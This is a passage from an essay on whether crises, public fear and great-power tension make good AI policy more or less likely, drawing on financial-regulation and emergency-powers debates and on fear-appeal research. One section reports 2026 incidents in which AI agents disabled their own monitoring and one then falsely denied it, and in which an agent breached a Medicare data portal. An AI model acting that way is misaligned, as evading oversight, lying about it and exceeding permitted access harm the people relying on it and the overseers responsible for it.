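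*The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) examines seven major laws from 1913 to 2020 and finds that close elections, a huge bank merger and a pandemic could each start a major reform. It also disputes the idea that Congress adopts ready-made solutions, since the people who promoted them rarely got them passed without large changes.

So legislatures do pass laws in calm times, but they may lack the will to pass strict ones. Romano found that the crisis laws contained more regulation, were more complex and led to more regulation afterwards, although one of the three crises had much less effect than the others. Laws from ordinary times sometimes reduced regulation slightly. If AI follows the same pattern, a peaceful decade would still produce AI laws, but they would restrict companies less.

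### Which mistake is worse

Coffee thought the "greater danger" was that Congress would do too little or nothing. Romano worried more about a bad law that nobody can remove. An example with invented numbers shows how they differ. Suppose a careful law would do 90 units of good and a hurried one would do 50. If Congress waits until it understands the problem, the industry may have regained its influence, and the chance of passing any law may be only 30%. Waiting would then do 27 units of good on average, so Congress should act at once. It should wait only if the chance of passing the careful law is above 56%. But if the hurried law would do more harm than good, waiting is better even if the careful law is very unlikely to pass.

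Much therefore depends on how quickly people can repair a hurried law. Coffee thought they usually remove the flaws fairly soon, and gave the internal controls rule as an example. Romano replied that the smallest companies had waited eight years for an exemption from that rule, and that it took an act of Congress. She also accused him of inconsistency, because if the industry dominates the regulators, as he believed, they can hardly be trusted to remove only the flaws.

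Both could be right about different parts of the same law. An industry will attack any rule that costs it money, useful or not, so its attacks remove some flaws along with some of the protection. Dodd-Frank put banks under special supervision once they had $50 billion in assets, and in 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion. Coffee thought the old threshold was probably too low and the new one might be too high. But a rule can also survive because it suits the largest firms. Romano quoted Lloyd Blankfein, then head of the bank Goldman Sachs, saying that burdensome regulation acted as "a bit of a moat" around its business. Leading AI companies might similarly come to favor a rule that only they can afford to obey.

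Romano believed Congress should give crisis laws an expiry date, so that legislators have to review them when they know more. Coffee thought this would simply give the industry another chance to win.

Romano's account of the Basel accords, international agreements on how much capital banks must hold, suggests that uncertainty and self-interest can lead to bad policy even when regulators have plenty of time and little public attention. Central bankers and regulators began work on the second accord in 1998 and approved it in 2004. They were experts, no banking crisis in their own countries was hurrying them, and newspapers mostly ignored them. National governments still traded favours over the details, and according to Romano, the accords made the crash of 2008 worse by encouraging banks all over the world to hold the same mortgage assets.

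Public anger can miss the problems that most need reform, and neither side measured this effect. Coffee suggested that the laws of the 1930s lasted because the crash of 1929 had produced vivid villains whose misconduct was the kind that the needed reforms addressed. In 2008 people hated the bank bailouts, although rescuing a large bank may be the best way to stop a panic from spreading, and they had no feelings about how much banks should be allowed to borrow. An angry public might likewise demand punishment for an AI company whose product had hurt a child, but take no interest in how the company tests its next model for dangerous abilities.

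### Do emergencies make governments panic?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American lawyers had a similar argument about emergency powers. Many civil libertarians held that frightened governments exaggerate threats and restrict freedom more than necessary. In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule called this the panic thesis and rejected it. They thought fear was just as likely to alert people to dangers they had ignored and motivate them to act. They also doubted the claim, similar to Romano's about financial rules, that governments keep the powers they take in emergencies.

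"Just as likely" was a guess about how often fear helps, and after the attacks fear both helped and misled people. Airline security procedures had been designed for hijackers who did not want to die and could not fly a plane. Fear drew attention to the neglected danger of suicidal hijackers who could fly, but it also led Americans to greatly overestimate their own chance of being directly affected by an attack.

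Mark Tushnet, another law professor, replied that an emergency can change policy in two ways. It may provide information, as when the 2001 attacks revealed what hijackers were prepared to do, or it may loosen the political constraints on leaders who already knew what they wanted. The attacks were mainly an opportunity for some officials, who had long feared terrorism at least that bad and may have cared less about civil liberties than most Americans did. Tushnet feared that politicians would use such moments to exploit biases in how people think, such as anchoring, the tendency to judge everything by the first figure or proposal one hears. Anchoring can make a harsh measure look moderate if a harsher one was proposed first.

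In *Emergencies and Political Change*, Posner and Vermeule (2004) accepted that emergencies widen what is politically possible but thought the results were often good. They argued that America abolished slavery because of the Civil War and owes social security and much of its labour law to the Great Depression. Wars have often led governments to extend the vote, because soldiers can reasonably demand a say in a country they have fought for. Politicians use tricks in ordinary times too, and Posner and Vermeule saw no reason to expect worse motives in an emergency.

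Their list of achievements is impressive but one-sided. It leaves out the removal of about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from their homes during the Second World War, for which Congress apologised in 1988. It also includes the income tax as a creation of the First World War, but Congress introduced the modern one in 1913, before the war began. Emergencies can make policy worse even when motives do not get worse, because the constraints they loosen had been blocking bad ideas as well as good ones. We should therefore expect more of both.

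Some of the reforms also came too slowly to be evidence for haste. Posner and Vermeule treated 1929 to 1945 as one emergency. Congress passed the Social Security Act in 1935, almost six years after the stock market crash, and a presidential committee had spent months preparing it. That looks more like the fright and the quiet period before the test ban than a crisis that leaves little time to respond.

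Vermeule added a further complication in *Libertarian Panics* (2005). If fear can make people exaggerate a foreign threat, it can also make them exaggerate the threat from their own government. He thought some of the alarm about the Patriot Act, the main American security law passed after the attacks, was a panic of this kind. Many people were afraid that the government would search their library records, but in September 2003 the Justice Department said that it had not yet used the power in question at all. (Critics could fairly answer that an unused power may still be dangerous.)

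This weakens both the panic thesis and the hope that fear will lead to safer AI, because fear no longer pushes policy in a predictable direction. A frightened public might demand strict licences for AI companies. It might equally see the licensing office as the beginning of a surveillance state, or want its own country to build the most powerful system before an enemy does.

The kind of emergency also matters. Coffee's argument requires a crash and an angry public, which can both occur in a country at peace. Most of Posner and Vermeule's examples involve war, but war mattered in them because a government needed its own people's help. An AI race between two governments would not obviously create that need, especially if machines did more of the work. Someone could therefore accept that domestic scares help pass laws and still think peace between great powers would reduce political will only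 a little.

### Inoculation

Bostrom was unsure whether preventing small and medium-sized catastrophes is good, because they might lead people to build defences against larger ones. Such a catastrophe would act like a vaccine, which exposes the body to a harmless version of a disease so that it can fight the real one. To work this way, a disaster has to resemble the larger danger, do little enough harm for society to recover, and leave behind defences that people maintain.

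A disaster can lead a government to prepare better for the next one, as it did in South Korea. An outbreak of the respiratory disease MERS killed 38 people there in 2015, and the government afterwards let regulators approve new diagnostic tests quickly in an emergency. The country was testing people on a large scale within weeks of COVID-19's arrival in early 2020. But a disaster can also weaken defences. After COVID-19, about half of American states restricted the emergency powers of public health officials, so some states may be less prepared for a worse pandemic than they were before.

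Tomasik thought that disasters more often lead to further disasters, because they make war more likely and wars tend to cause other wars. The First World War led governments to create the League of Nations to prevent another war, but it also left grievances and economic damage that helped cause one.

Small changes in such judgements can reverse the answer. Suppose a medium-sized disaster has a 60% chance of prompting defences that cut the risk of an existential catastrophe by 30%, and a 40% chance of creating hostility that raises it by 50%. On average, the risk goes up by 2%. If the chances are 65% and 35% instead, the risk goes down by 2%. Nobody knows these numbers to within five points, so Bostrom's question mark seems right. The disaster would also do direct harm, which counts against it whatever happens afterwards.

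Tomasik's fear seems better founded for disasters that people can blame on an enemy. A pandemic or a cyberattack that one government traced to another could easily lead to war. An accident that embarrassed a single company probably would not, and people might learn nearly as much from it.

### Governing AI after a crisis

The British policy institute Chatham House published the fullest version of this argument for AI in March 2026. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026) argued that binding international rules were close to impossible for the time being, because America and China both wanted the advantage, other countries wanted access to the technology, and regulators had far less money and expertise than the companies. It argued that a crisis, such as a chain of failures in financial markets or an AI system escaping human control, could briefly make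 doing nothing worse than cooperating.

They did not want such a crisis, and they called their approach "explicitly second-best". They also did not think a crisis would be enough, so they looked for four conditions: people see the event as a shared threat, somebody has accepted authority to act, institutions already exist to carry out decisions, and the main players' interests align for long enough to make the change last. They drew these conditions from three earlier crises. One was WannaCry, malicious software that locked more than 200,000 computers within a day in 2017 and disrupted British hospitals.

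| | Financial crisis, 2007–08 | WannaCry, 2017 | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen as a shared threat? | Yes, and experts understood how it spread | Yes, it hit hospitals and companies at random | Partly, but countries argued about where the virus came from |
| Accepted authority? | Central banks and finance ministries | Technical experts, including a new British cyber agency | The World Health Organization advised, but each country decided for itself |
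| Institutions ready? | Yes | In Britain, but hardly any internationally | Yes, but weak |
| Interests in line? | Yes, since every major economy was suffering | Among the experts, who shared information informally | Rarely |
| Result | A new international board and stricter capital rules | A more centralised British response to cyberattacks | A patchwork of national policies |

Three cases are too few to establish four conditions, especially when the same people judge both the conditions and the results. COVID-19 is the most informative of the three. It killed more than seven million people by the official count, so if cooperation depended on the size of the disaster, it should have produced the most.

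Wilkinson and colleagues also cited the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986, which led to international agreements that the Cold War had blocked. Within five months, governments adopted two conventions, but these were the easier agreements, covering only how to warn and help one another after an accident. They did not adopt the harder one, on the safety of the power stations themselves, until 1994, when the Cold War was over and the world was calmer.

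The study mainly advised governments to prepare by drafting "off-the-shelf" treaties, agreeing in advance on what would trigger emergency powers, and giving official AI safety institutes a formal role in a crisis. Romano objected to ready-made solutions that people had designed for some other problem and nobody had examined properly. A treaty that experts had drafted for AI and debated for two quiet years could avoid both faults. Governments could then write rules in calm periods, as the calm thesis suggests, and pass them when a crisis comes, as Coffee suggests.

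The study's pessimism is now partly out of date. It described global talks on AI as stalled, but America and China resumed theirs later that year without waiting for a disaster. However, what they have agreed to so far is much weaker than the binding rules discussed in the study.

### Would warning shots help?

A warning shot is a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that could move people to act against a larger danger. Tushnet's distinction helps explain why one might have that effect. It could provide information, by showing sceptics that an AI system will do something its makers tried to prevent. It could also loosen constraints on officials who were already worried, letting them do what voters or companies had resisted. And if the same event could have happened with any country's systems, it might make rival countries' interests more alike.

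A crisis may not lead to good policy, partly because it may be unclear what the event shows. Most software accidents have an ordinary explanation, such as a badly written instruction or a missing safeguard, and the company can fix that fault and declare the problem solved. People who didn't already fear AI will see the accident as a bug rather than a warning.

The public may also learn the wrong lesson. Governments could have learned from WannaCry not to stockpile software flaws, since the attackers used one that an American intelligence agency had discovered and kept secret, but most of the practical advice afterwards was to install updates. Similarly, an AI system that helped a terrorist would probably lead to rules about terrorists, which might do little to stop a system from acting against its own makers.

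People may get used to frequent small incidents. An engineer sees each one that ends without much harm as a sign of danger, but everyone else can take it as proof that things turn out all right. NASA's managers came to accept damage to the space shuttle's seals in this way before the *Challenger* exploded in 1986.

Finally, the warning may come too late or not at all. The most dangerous system might behave well until it was capable enough to succeed in doing harm. The first clear sign of danger would then be the catastrophe itself. Or an alarming accident might come only a few months before an unrecoverable one, and legislatures seldom act that fast. A plan that depends on a warning shot therefore needs an accident that is alarming but recoverable, early enough to allow a response, and people ready to interpret it.

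### What the incidents of 2026 changed

Several AI incidents that became public in 2026 offer an early test. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026) reports that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most from May or June, of misbehavior by its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves). Four days later the company described two more, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the software that monitored them. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

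The clearest effect of these disclosures was to give outsiders a public list of real cases. Before, those who worried about such behaviour had to rely mostly on experiments. But the cases are still open to interpretation. OpenAI thought the two from October might be harmless over-persistence, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. By early December, no new legal duty had demonstrably come from the list.

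In one of the June incidents, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not hear of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, published by Information Age in November 2026, reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The breach had clearly put AI on the government's agenda, and ministers were planning tougher rules. But those plans are some way from becoming law, and the industry has time to argue over the details.

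The quickest response in America came from the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency that already had the power to act. In October it confirmed that it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for documents. It reportedly wanted records of safety incidents and safeguards, among other things (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). The inquiry changed what the companies have to tell the government, but it had not yet produced a penalty or a new rule. It began in the summer, so the news of the Medicare breach in September cannot have started it. Still, its speed fits Wilkinson and colleagues' view that crises mostly put existing institutions to work.

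Congress had proposed bills but passed no law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would also make developers liable when their models unintentionally harm third parties. This rule would cover incidents like the Medicare breach, which suggests that the bill's drafters had them in mind. But most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and it had only one Republican backer. Legislators also had other reasons to act in 2026, including rapid progress in AI and warnings from experts, so it is unclear how much the incidents contributed.

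Some of the firmest steps had other causes. California's law on advanced AI came into force in January 2026, before any of these incidents. It requires large developers to publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). When Anthropic postponed training its next model, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that no incident had prompted the decision. These steps are modest compared with a binding treaty, but they are evidence that governments and companies can act without a disaster.

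The incidents were also a weak test of what a real crisis would do. By the prime minister's account, the worst known effect on the Australian public was small, and most people's lives went on as before. Lawmakers had also had little time to respond. By early December 2026, three months had passed since the Australian government learned of the breach, whereas Congress took about eight months to pass Sarbanes-Oxley after Enron went bankrupt and 22 months to pass Dodd-Frank after Lehman Brothers did. Any of the bills in Congress that do not pass by 3 January 2027 will expire with the current Congress, and their supporters will have to start again.

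## Does alarm about AI help or hurt?

Arguments as well as accidents can frighten people about AI. For several years, scientists, authors and the heads of AI companies have publicly warned that AI could kill most or all people. Premise 4 depends on these warnings too. If fear of AI makes people pay attention and act, calming them would remove something useful even in a world at peace.

### When fear fits

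Philosophers say that an emotion fits its object when the object is the way the emotion makes it seem. Fear makes things seem dangerous, so it fits a tiger but not a toy tiger. Calm can also fail to fit. If AI is likely to cause a catastrophe within a few years, someone who hears this and feels no alarm has either got the facts wrong or not taken them in.

Fear can fit a situation, meaning that the feared danger is real, without being useful. A climber on a narrow ledge is right to think that she could die, but trembling makes her more likely to fall. Fear can also be useful when it doesn't fit, as when a child keeps away from a deep pond because he thinks a monster lives in it. In *The Moralistic Fallacy* (2000), Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson warned against concluding that an emotion does not fit because it would be wrong or unwise to feel it. Someone who argues that the danger of extinction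 from AI cannot be serious because talking about it only upsets people makes this mistake. Assuming that more fear must help if the danger is real is also a mistake.

How much fear is appropriate depends on the size of the risk, which experts disagree about. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over our future. Their median answer was 5% and their average was 16%. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, now thinks the risk of an AI takeover in the next year alone is closer to 10% than to 1%. At a 10% risk, even if only one takeover in ten killed most people, each of us would have nearly a 1% chance of dying that way within the year, several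 times a healthy forty-year-old's chance of dying of anything else.

We can learn from psychology how fear affects people, but not whether Christiano's estimate is right. A defender of the calm thesis can accept that fear may be warranted, since good decisions require both an accurate view of the danger and enough composure to act on it.

### The warnings and their critics

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, put their conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" means superintelligence, and they want governments to stop everyone from building it. People who believe the title have a reason to say so plainly, because a softer version would mislead their readers.

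Christiano had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and developers to make it safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). But in September 2026 he warned that "most people could die". At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. His host, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, compared people supervising a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult", as Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'*.

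Christiano's warning was frightening, but he gave it calmly, with a probability, a time frame and a specific proposal. He wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which he thought might take six to twelve months. Otherwise, he argued, if a company slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal its methods and race ahead. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself, and he admitted that few people share his view.

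Dario Amodei of Anthropic takes the risk from AI seriously, but in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* he criticised "doomerism", by which he meant treating the end of the world as inevitable or thinking about it in a quasi-religious way. He believed that sensational voices dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024 and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. In his account, this caused a backlash, and by 2025 politicians cared more about AI's opportunities than its risks. He wanted limited rules for now, and stronger ones if better evidence of danger appeared.

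Yet Amodei also wrote that "humanity needs to wake up" and that he hoped to jolt people awake, so he wants some alarm. He differs from Yudkowsky and Soares mainly over how certain the danger is and how to talk about it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, accused him of posing as the reasonable man between two extremes and of attacking people who speak too plainly. Amodei's middle position may sound sober, but it is wrong if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger.

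Amodei's evidence for a backlash is mostly that politicians lost interest in AI's risks after the alarm of 2023. But between 2023 and 2025 America also changed its government, and the AI industry became richer and better organised. Either could explain the loss of interest. The alarm also came shortly before the international declaration on AI safety that Ord counted as progress.

Other critics are concerned about how powerful people respond to alarm. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they worried about what Google might do with advanced AI, and several of Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI partly because they worried about safety. Fear of AI helped to create two of the leading competitors in the race, and in Armstrong's model extra teams usually make a race more dangerous. It is hard to say whether the world would be safer without these companies, because both have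 also done a lot of safety research, their leaders now support slowing down, and investors might well have funded a race anyway.

Fear can also justify secrecy and the concentration of power. Better security would make AI methods harder to steal, as Christiano wants, but it might also make companies harder for outsiders to check. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considered whether a civilisation might need pervasive surveillance to survive technologies that let small groups cause mass destruction. He did not simply recommend surveillance, and he discussed how badly it could go wrong, but a frightened government might adopt it and ignore his warnings.

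### Does talk of extinction crowd out other concerns?

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* called talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday" fearmongering and urged people to stop it when AI was already doing harm. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply in a scholarly journal, argues that people should take even an unlikely disaster seriously if it would be big enough. Both sides could accept that and still disagree about how much attention the disaster should get. If people can worry about only so much, warnings about extinction might make them care less about biased software or faked videos.

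Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in America and Britain. Some participants saw five headlines about AI as an existential threat, others saw headlines about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. Everyone then rated various outcomes. The table gives the average effect of the existential threat headlines compared with no headlines.

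| What people rated | Scale | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether AI could cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Not reported | +0.25 |
| Whether AI could cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12 |
| How likely immediate harms are | 1 to 10 | Not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How serious immediate harms would be | 1 to 10 | Not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

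The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm and, if anything, slightly more likely to think AI could do immediate harm. Only the drop of 0.42 points supports the critics, and it was on the edge of statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests and did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

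Hoes and Gilardi's study is good evidence that reading a few headlines about extinction from AI does not make people stop caring about its present harms. But the critics were also worried about newspaper coverage, research budgets and legislators' time, which are all limited. A committee that spends the morning on extinction cannot spend the same morning on faked videos, even if its members care about both. Hoes and Gilardi did not study committees, and they measured opinions immediately after a single reading, whereas the public has heard these warnings for years.

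### Fear with something to do about it

Health campaigners have long used frightening messages, so researchers know a good deal about when such messages work. The communication scholar Kim Witte argued in 1992 that people who see one judge both how bad the threat is and whether they can do anything effective about it. If they think they can, they try to control the danger, for example by giving up smoking. If they feel threatened but helpless, they try to control their fear instead, perhaps by ignoring the message or deciding it is exaggerated. This resembles the defensive avoidance that Janis and Mann described in people who see no good option.

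In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined results from 248 groups of participants, more than 27,000 people in all. Frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations on average. The effect was 0.43 when the message also told people they could do something effective, and 0.21 when it didn't. Fear therefore helped even without such advice, more than Witte's model would suggest. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions in which it reliably backfired. Frightening messages worked better for things people do once, such as getting a vaccination, than for things they have to keep doing.

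AI is a harder case than smoking. A smoker can stop smoking, but someone who reads that AI may kill everyone cannot secure OpenAI's computers or negotiate with China. The most she can do is join others in pressing the people who can, and that pressure has to last for years. She also has to believe that enough others will join and that the resulting policy would work.

In one experiment, an Oxford master's student gave each of 1,200 Americans a frightening article about AI catastrophe, a hopeful one about efforts to prevent it, a mixture of the two, or nothing. The frightening article raised estimates of existential risk the most, with 9% of its readers giving the highest rating, compared with 2% of people who read nothing. It also increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. But all three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, and the hopeful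 one increased it at least as much as the frightening one, apparently because its readers came away thinking regulation would work.

These results fit the health research fairly well, but there was only one article of each kind, so something other than the articles' emotion could explain the difference. The student also warned that the analysis tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Still, the analysis suggests that the right amount of fear depends on the policy. People may need to be quite frightened to support stopping AI development, but may need confidence in government to support regulating it.

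In 2026 some people interested in AI safety argued that governments should treat the psychological climate as a factor in policymaking. On this view, years of abstract, dire warnings could weaken legislators' confidence that anything will work, and they would then postpone decisions, make symbolic gestures or leave everything to experts. Congress regulated railways and electricity without understanding the engineering, because the harms were visible and legislators trusted the tools they had. It did much worse with financial derivatives and internet platforms, whose harms were diffuse.

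Nobody has tracked legislators' confidence over time and shown that warnings reduce it, as this argument claims, and the examples have other explanations, including lobbying. If the argument is right, warnings paired with a believable plan should produce more laws than equally frightening warnings without one.

### What moves people to act

Warnings about extinction do poorly when people compare them with other messages about AI. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages on six themes. Each person saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last.

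Trippenbach and colleagues, who mostly work for campaigning and communications organisations, suggested that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers outside their experience. Their own results count against the first explanation and suggest that remoteness puts people off more than death does. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and people in focus groups on children's safety kept mentioning teenagers who had killed themselves after using chatbots.

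The method only ranks messages against each other, so one of them has to come last. It cannot show that talk of extinction does harm or fails to help, because every group received messages. People may also be poor judges of what would make them act.

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults and found much the same. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 essay by a technology founder, reports that environmental harms scored 100 on the trial's index of willingness to act, job losses 58 and extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. PauseAI, a group that campaigns against extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its biggest protest, in London. The essay contrasts this with a petition of more than 1,800 names that stopped a data centre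 in a small American town. The comparison is unfair to PauseAI, because signing a petition takes far less effort than going to a protest.

The same essay cites a five-country survey by the Seismic Foundation to claim that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, despite the warnings. But Trippenbach, of the foundation, and colleagues cited the survey as evidence that such concern was holding steady at around 60%. Because these accounts differ so much, it would be rash to conclude that the warnings have backfired.

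A longer warning can change minds, at least among people who come to hear it. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people before and after a Harvard event of about an hour, where Soares presented the case in his book and answered objections. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the average estimate of existential risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, it rose by 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

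The study had no control group, one of the two researchers was the speaker, and people who choose to attend such an event are unusual. Attendees also became more confident in their estimates, which is welcome if the speaker was right. But they all heard the same case, so any mistake in it would have misled them all in the same direction.

Polls suggest that most people are already uneasy about AI. In June 2026, 56% of 1,007 likely American voters were more concerned than excited about its growth, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). In the same poll, 86% of voters, and 83% of Republicans, wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, and people tend to agree with statements that a pollster reads to them, so 86% is probably too high. On questions that offered a choice, support for oversight ranged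 from 59% to 78%, depending on the wording. Attitudes in Britain look similar. In the survey *UK Compass*, 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe.

People can be concerned about AI without making it a priority. Trippenbach and colleagues reported that people in five countries ranked it below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment when they named important problems. Giving people a reason to act on the concern they already have may therefore achieve more than making them more afraid.

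Some campaigners want to start with familiar harms and work up to catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes American focus groups in which such a message appealed to men and women on both the left and the right. The message began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, and ended with catastrophe. Focus groups are small, so the approach is promising but unproven.

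Relying on present harms has two problems. First, people who oppose a data centre because of their electricity bills may be satisfied with cheaper electricity, which would do nothing about dangerous models. Second, a narrow concern takes time to broaden. The essay's best example is Britain's Online Safety Act, which followed the death of Molly Russell, a teenager who had seen harmful material on social media. The law covers far more than the harm that made her case famous, but Parliament passed it almost six years after she died. A delay that long would be too slow for AI if Christiano is even roughly right about the timing.

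### Who gains from alarm, and who gains from calm

An appeal for calm can help people who profit when governments do nothing. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) report an experiment with 2,142 Americans in which those who read positive messages about AI's effect on the environment became less supportive of regulating AI and more supportive of subsidising it. The messages were about the environment, not safety, but a company that wanted to avoid safety rules would have reason to try something similar.

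The AI industry has the money to lobby. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that AI companies and their allies outnumbered everyone else by more than eight to one in meetings with British ministers. In America, a political fund aligned with OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has $125 million. Anthropic has given $20 million to an opposing group.

Alarm can also serve the interests of those who raise it. Charities that work on extinction risk need donors to believe in it, and a government that wants emergency powers needs an emergency to justify them. A company that warns about its own product also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful. An opinion piece in The Wire asked why "Dr Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", and suggested that talking about a hypothetical threat costs AI companies less than dealing with the harm they already do.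 Quartz described Amodei's essay as a warning delivered from "a podium built out of venture capital". In November 2026, as Anthropic's shares began trading, Kennedy (2026) joked in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* that the company's new investors could hardly say Amodei hadn't warned them.

Critics of alarm have interests too. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of spreading fear to get rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI. The worry is reasonable, but Meta was giving its models away at the time, and strict rules would probably have hurt the company.

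Motives are poor evidence about whether AI is dangerous, because a person can profit from saying something true. They matter more for deciding whom to believe when we can't check a claim ourselves, and then it helps to ask what the speaker would lose if people acted on the claim. Amodei called for rules on every leading company, but those rules might cost Anthropic less than they cost smaller rivals. Christiano asked companies, including the one whose foundation he helps to oversee, to stop some of their most valuable work, so commercial interest is a poor explanation of his warning. The same test applies to reassurance, which would be most convincing from a safety researcher whose funding depends on the danger being real.

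## Can the claim be turned into policy?

Calm can improve decisions about AI only if someone can bring it about before people make those decisions. Premise 5 is that this can be done. It looks doubtful for the world as a whole, but more plausible for the cabinets, regulators and company boards that will make the decisions.

### Broad and targeted efforts

In 2013 the philosopher Nick Beckstead contrasted broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future. A targeted attempt, like AI safety research, deals with a particular danger. A broad one, such as promoting peace or improving institutions, tries to leave people better able to cope with whatever happens. Many efforts fall in between, including a treaty on military AI.

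Broad efforts can help with dangers that nobody has thought of. Hardly anyone in 1930 could have worked on preventing nuclear war, but people could have worked on keeping Europe at peace, and success would have made the arrival of the atomic bomb less dangerous. People now know roughly what worries them about transformative AI, so they can work directly on testing, security or law, with fewer uncertain steps between the work and the result.

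80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, which assesses whether people should make a career of preventing great-power war, imagines a "tension metre" that reads high during a world war and low in the years after the Soviet Union fell. It argues that a high reading should make us much more worried about the coming decades. It estimates that the chance of a war between great powers before 2050 is about one in three, and that the chance of war directly causing an existential catastrophe in the next century is between 0.05% and 2%.

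It recommends the problem as one of the most pressing, but with reservations. Reducing the risk "seems very difficult", and thousands of people in governments, universities and think tanks already work on it. Someone might do more good by working directly on AI, biological weapons or nuclear weapons. The five kinds of work it suggests have much narrower goals than world peace. They include becoming an expert on a dangerous relationship, such as the one between America and China, and learning to manage international crises. Much of this would help governments handle tension without necessarily reducing it.

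### Why tension is hard to lower

Nobody controls how tense the world is. In 2022 China withdrew from climate talks with the United States over American behaviour towards Taiwan. Anyone who had spent years building trust between the two countries' climate officials could have seen much of that trust disappear in a week, through no fault of their own. Even a president who wants better relations depends on a rival's cooperation, and on pilots and ship captains not making mistakes.

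Success also tends to come slowly. France and West Germany signed their treaty of friendship in 1963, eighteen years after the Second World War, even though they had a common enemy to encourage them. By comparison, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the length of the tasks AI can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. If that continued for two years, the length would grow 64-fold. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

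If a peace programme worked, its funders would struggle to find out. 80,000 Hours counts about two great-power wars a century over the past 500 years, or a 2% chance each year. If a programme halved that to 1%, the chance of getting through the next eighty years without such a war would rise from 20% to 45%. Eighty years of peace would therefore be only modest evidence that the programme had worked.

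It is unclear whether some measures would help even if they succeeded. Friendlier governments might copy one another's AI policies and all make the same mistake, whereas hostile ones might make different mistakes. Rivalry can speed up work on defences as well as on weapons. And if calm reduces a country's political will to regulate, a successful programme could leave it with weaker laws.

### A rough estimate

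A calculation makes these obstacles easier to compare. Suppose a foundation spends $100 million on reducing tension between great powers. The figures below are illustrative because nobody has measured them.

- The chance that the main decisions about AI depend on international tension is 50%.
- If they do depend on it, today's tension makes them worse by enough to add two percentage points to existential risk, compared with a calm world.
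- The programme removes a thousandth of the tension, and the added risk falls in proportion.

Multiplying these gives 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.001, or 0.00001. The programme would lower existential risk by one chance in 100,000.

| What changes | Reduction in existential risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 100,000 |
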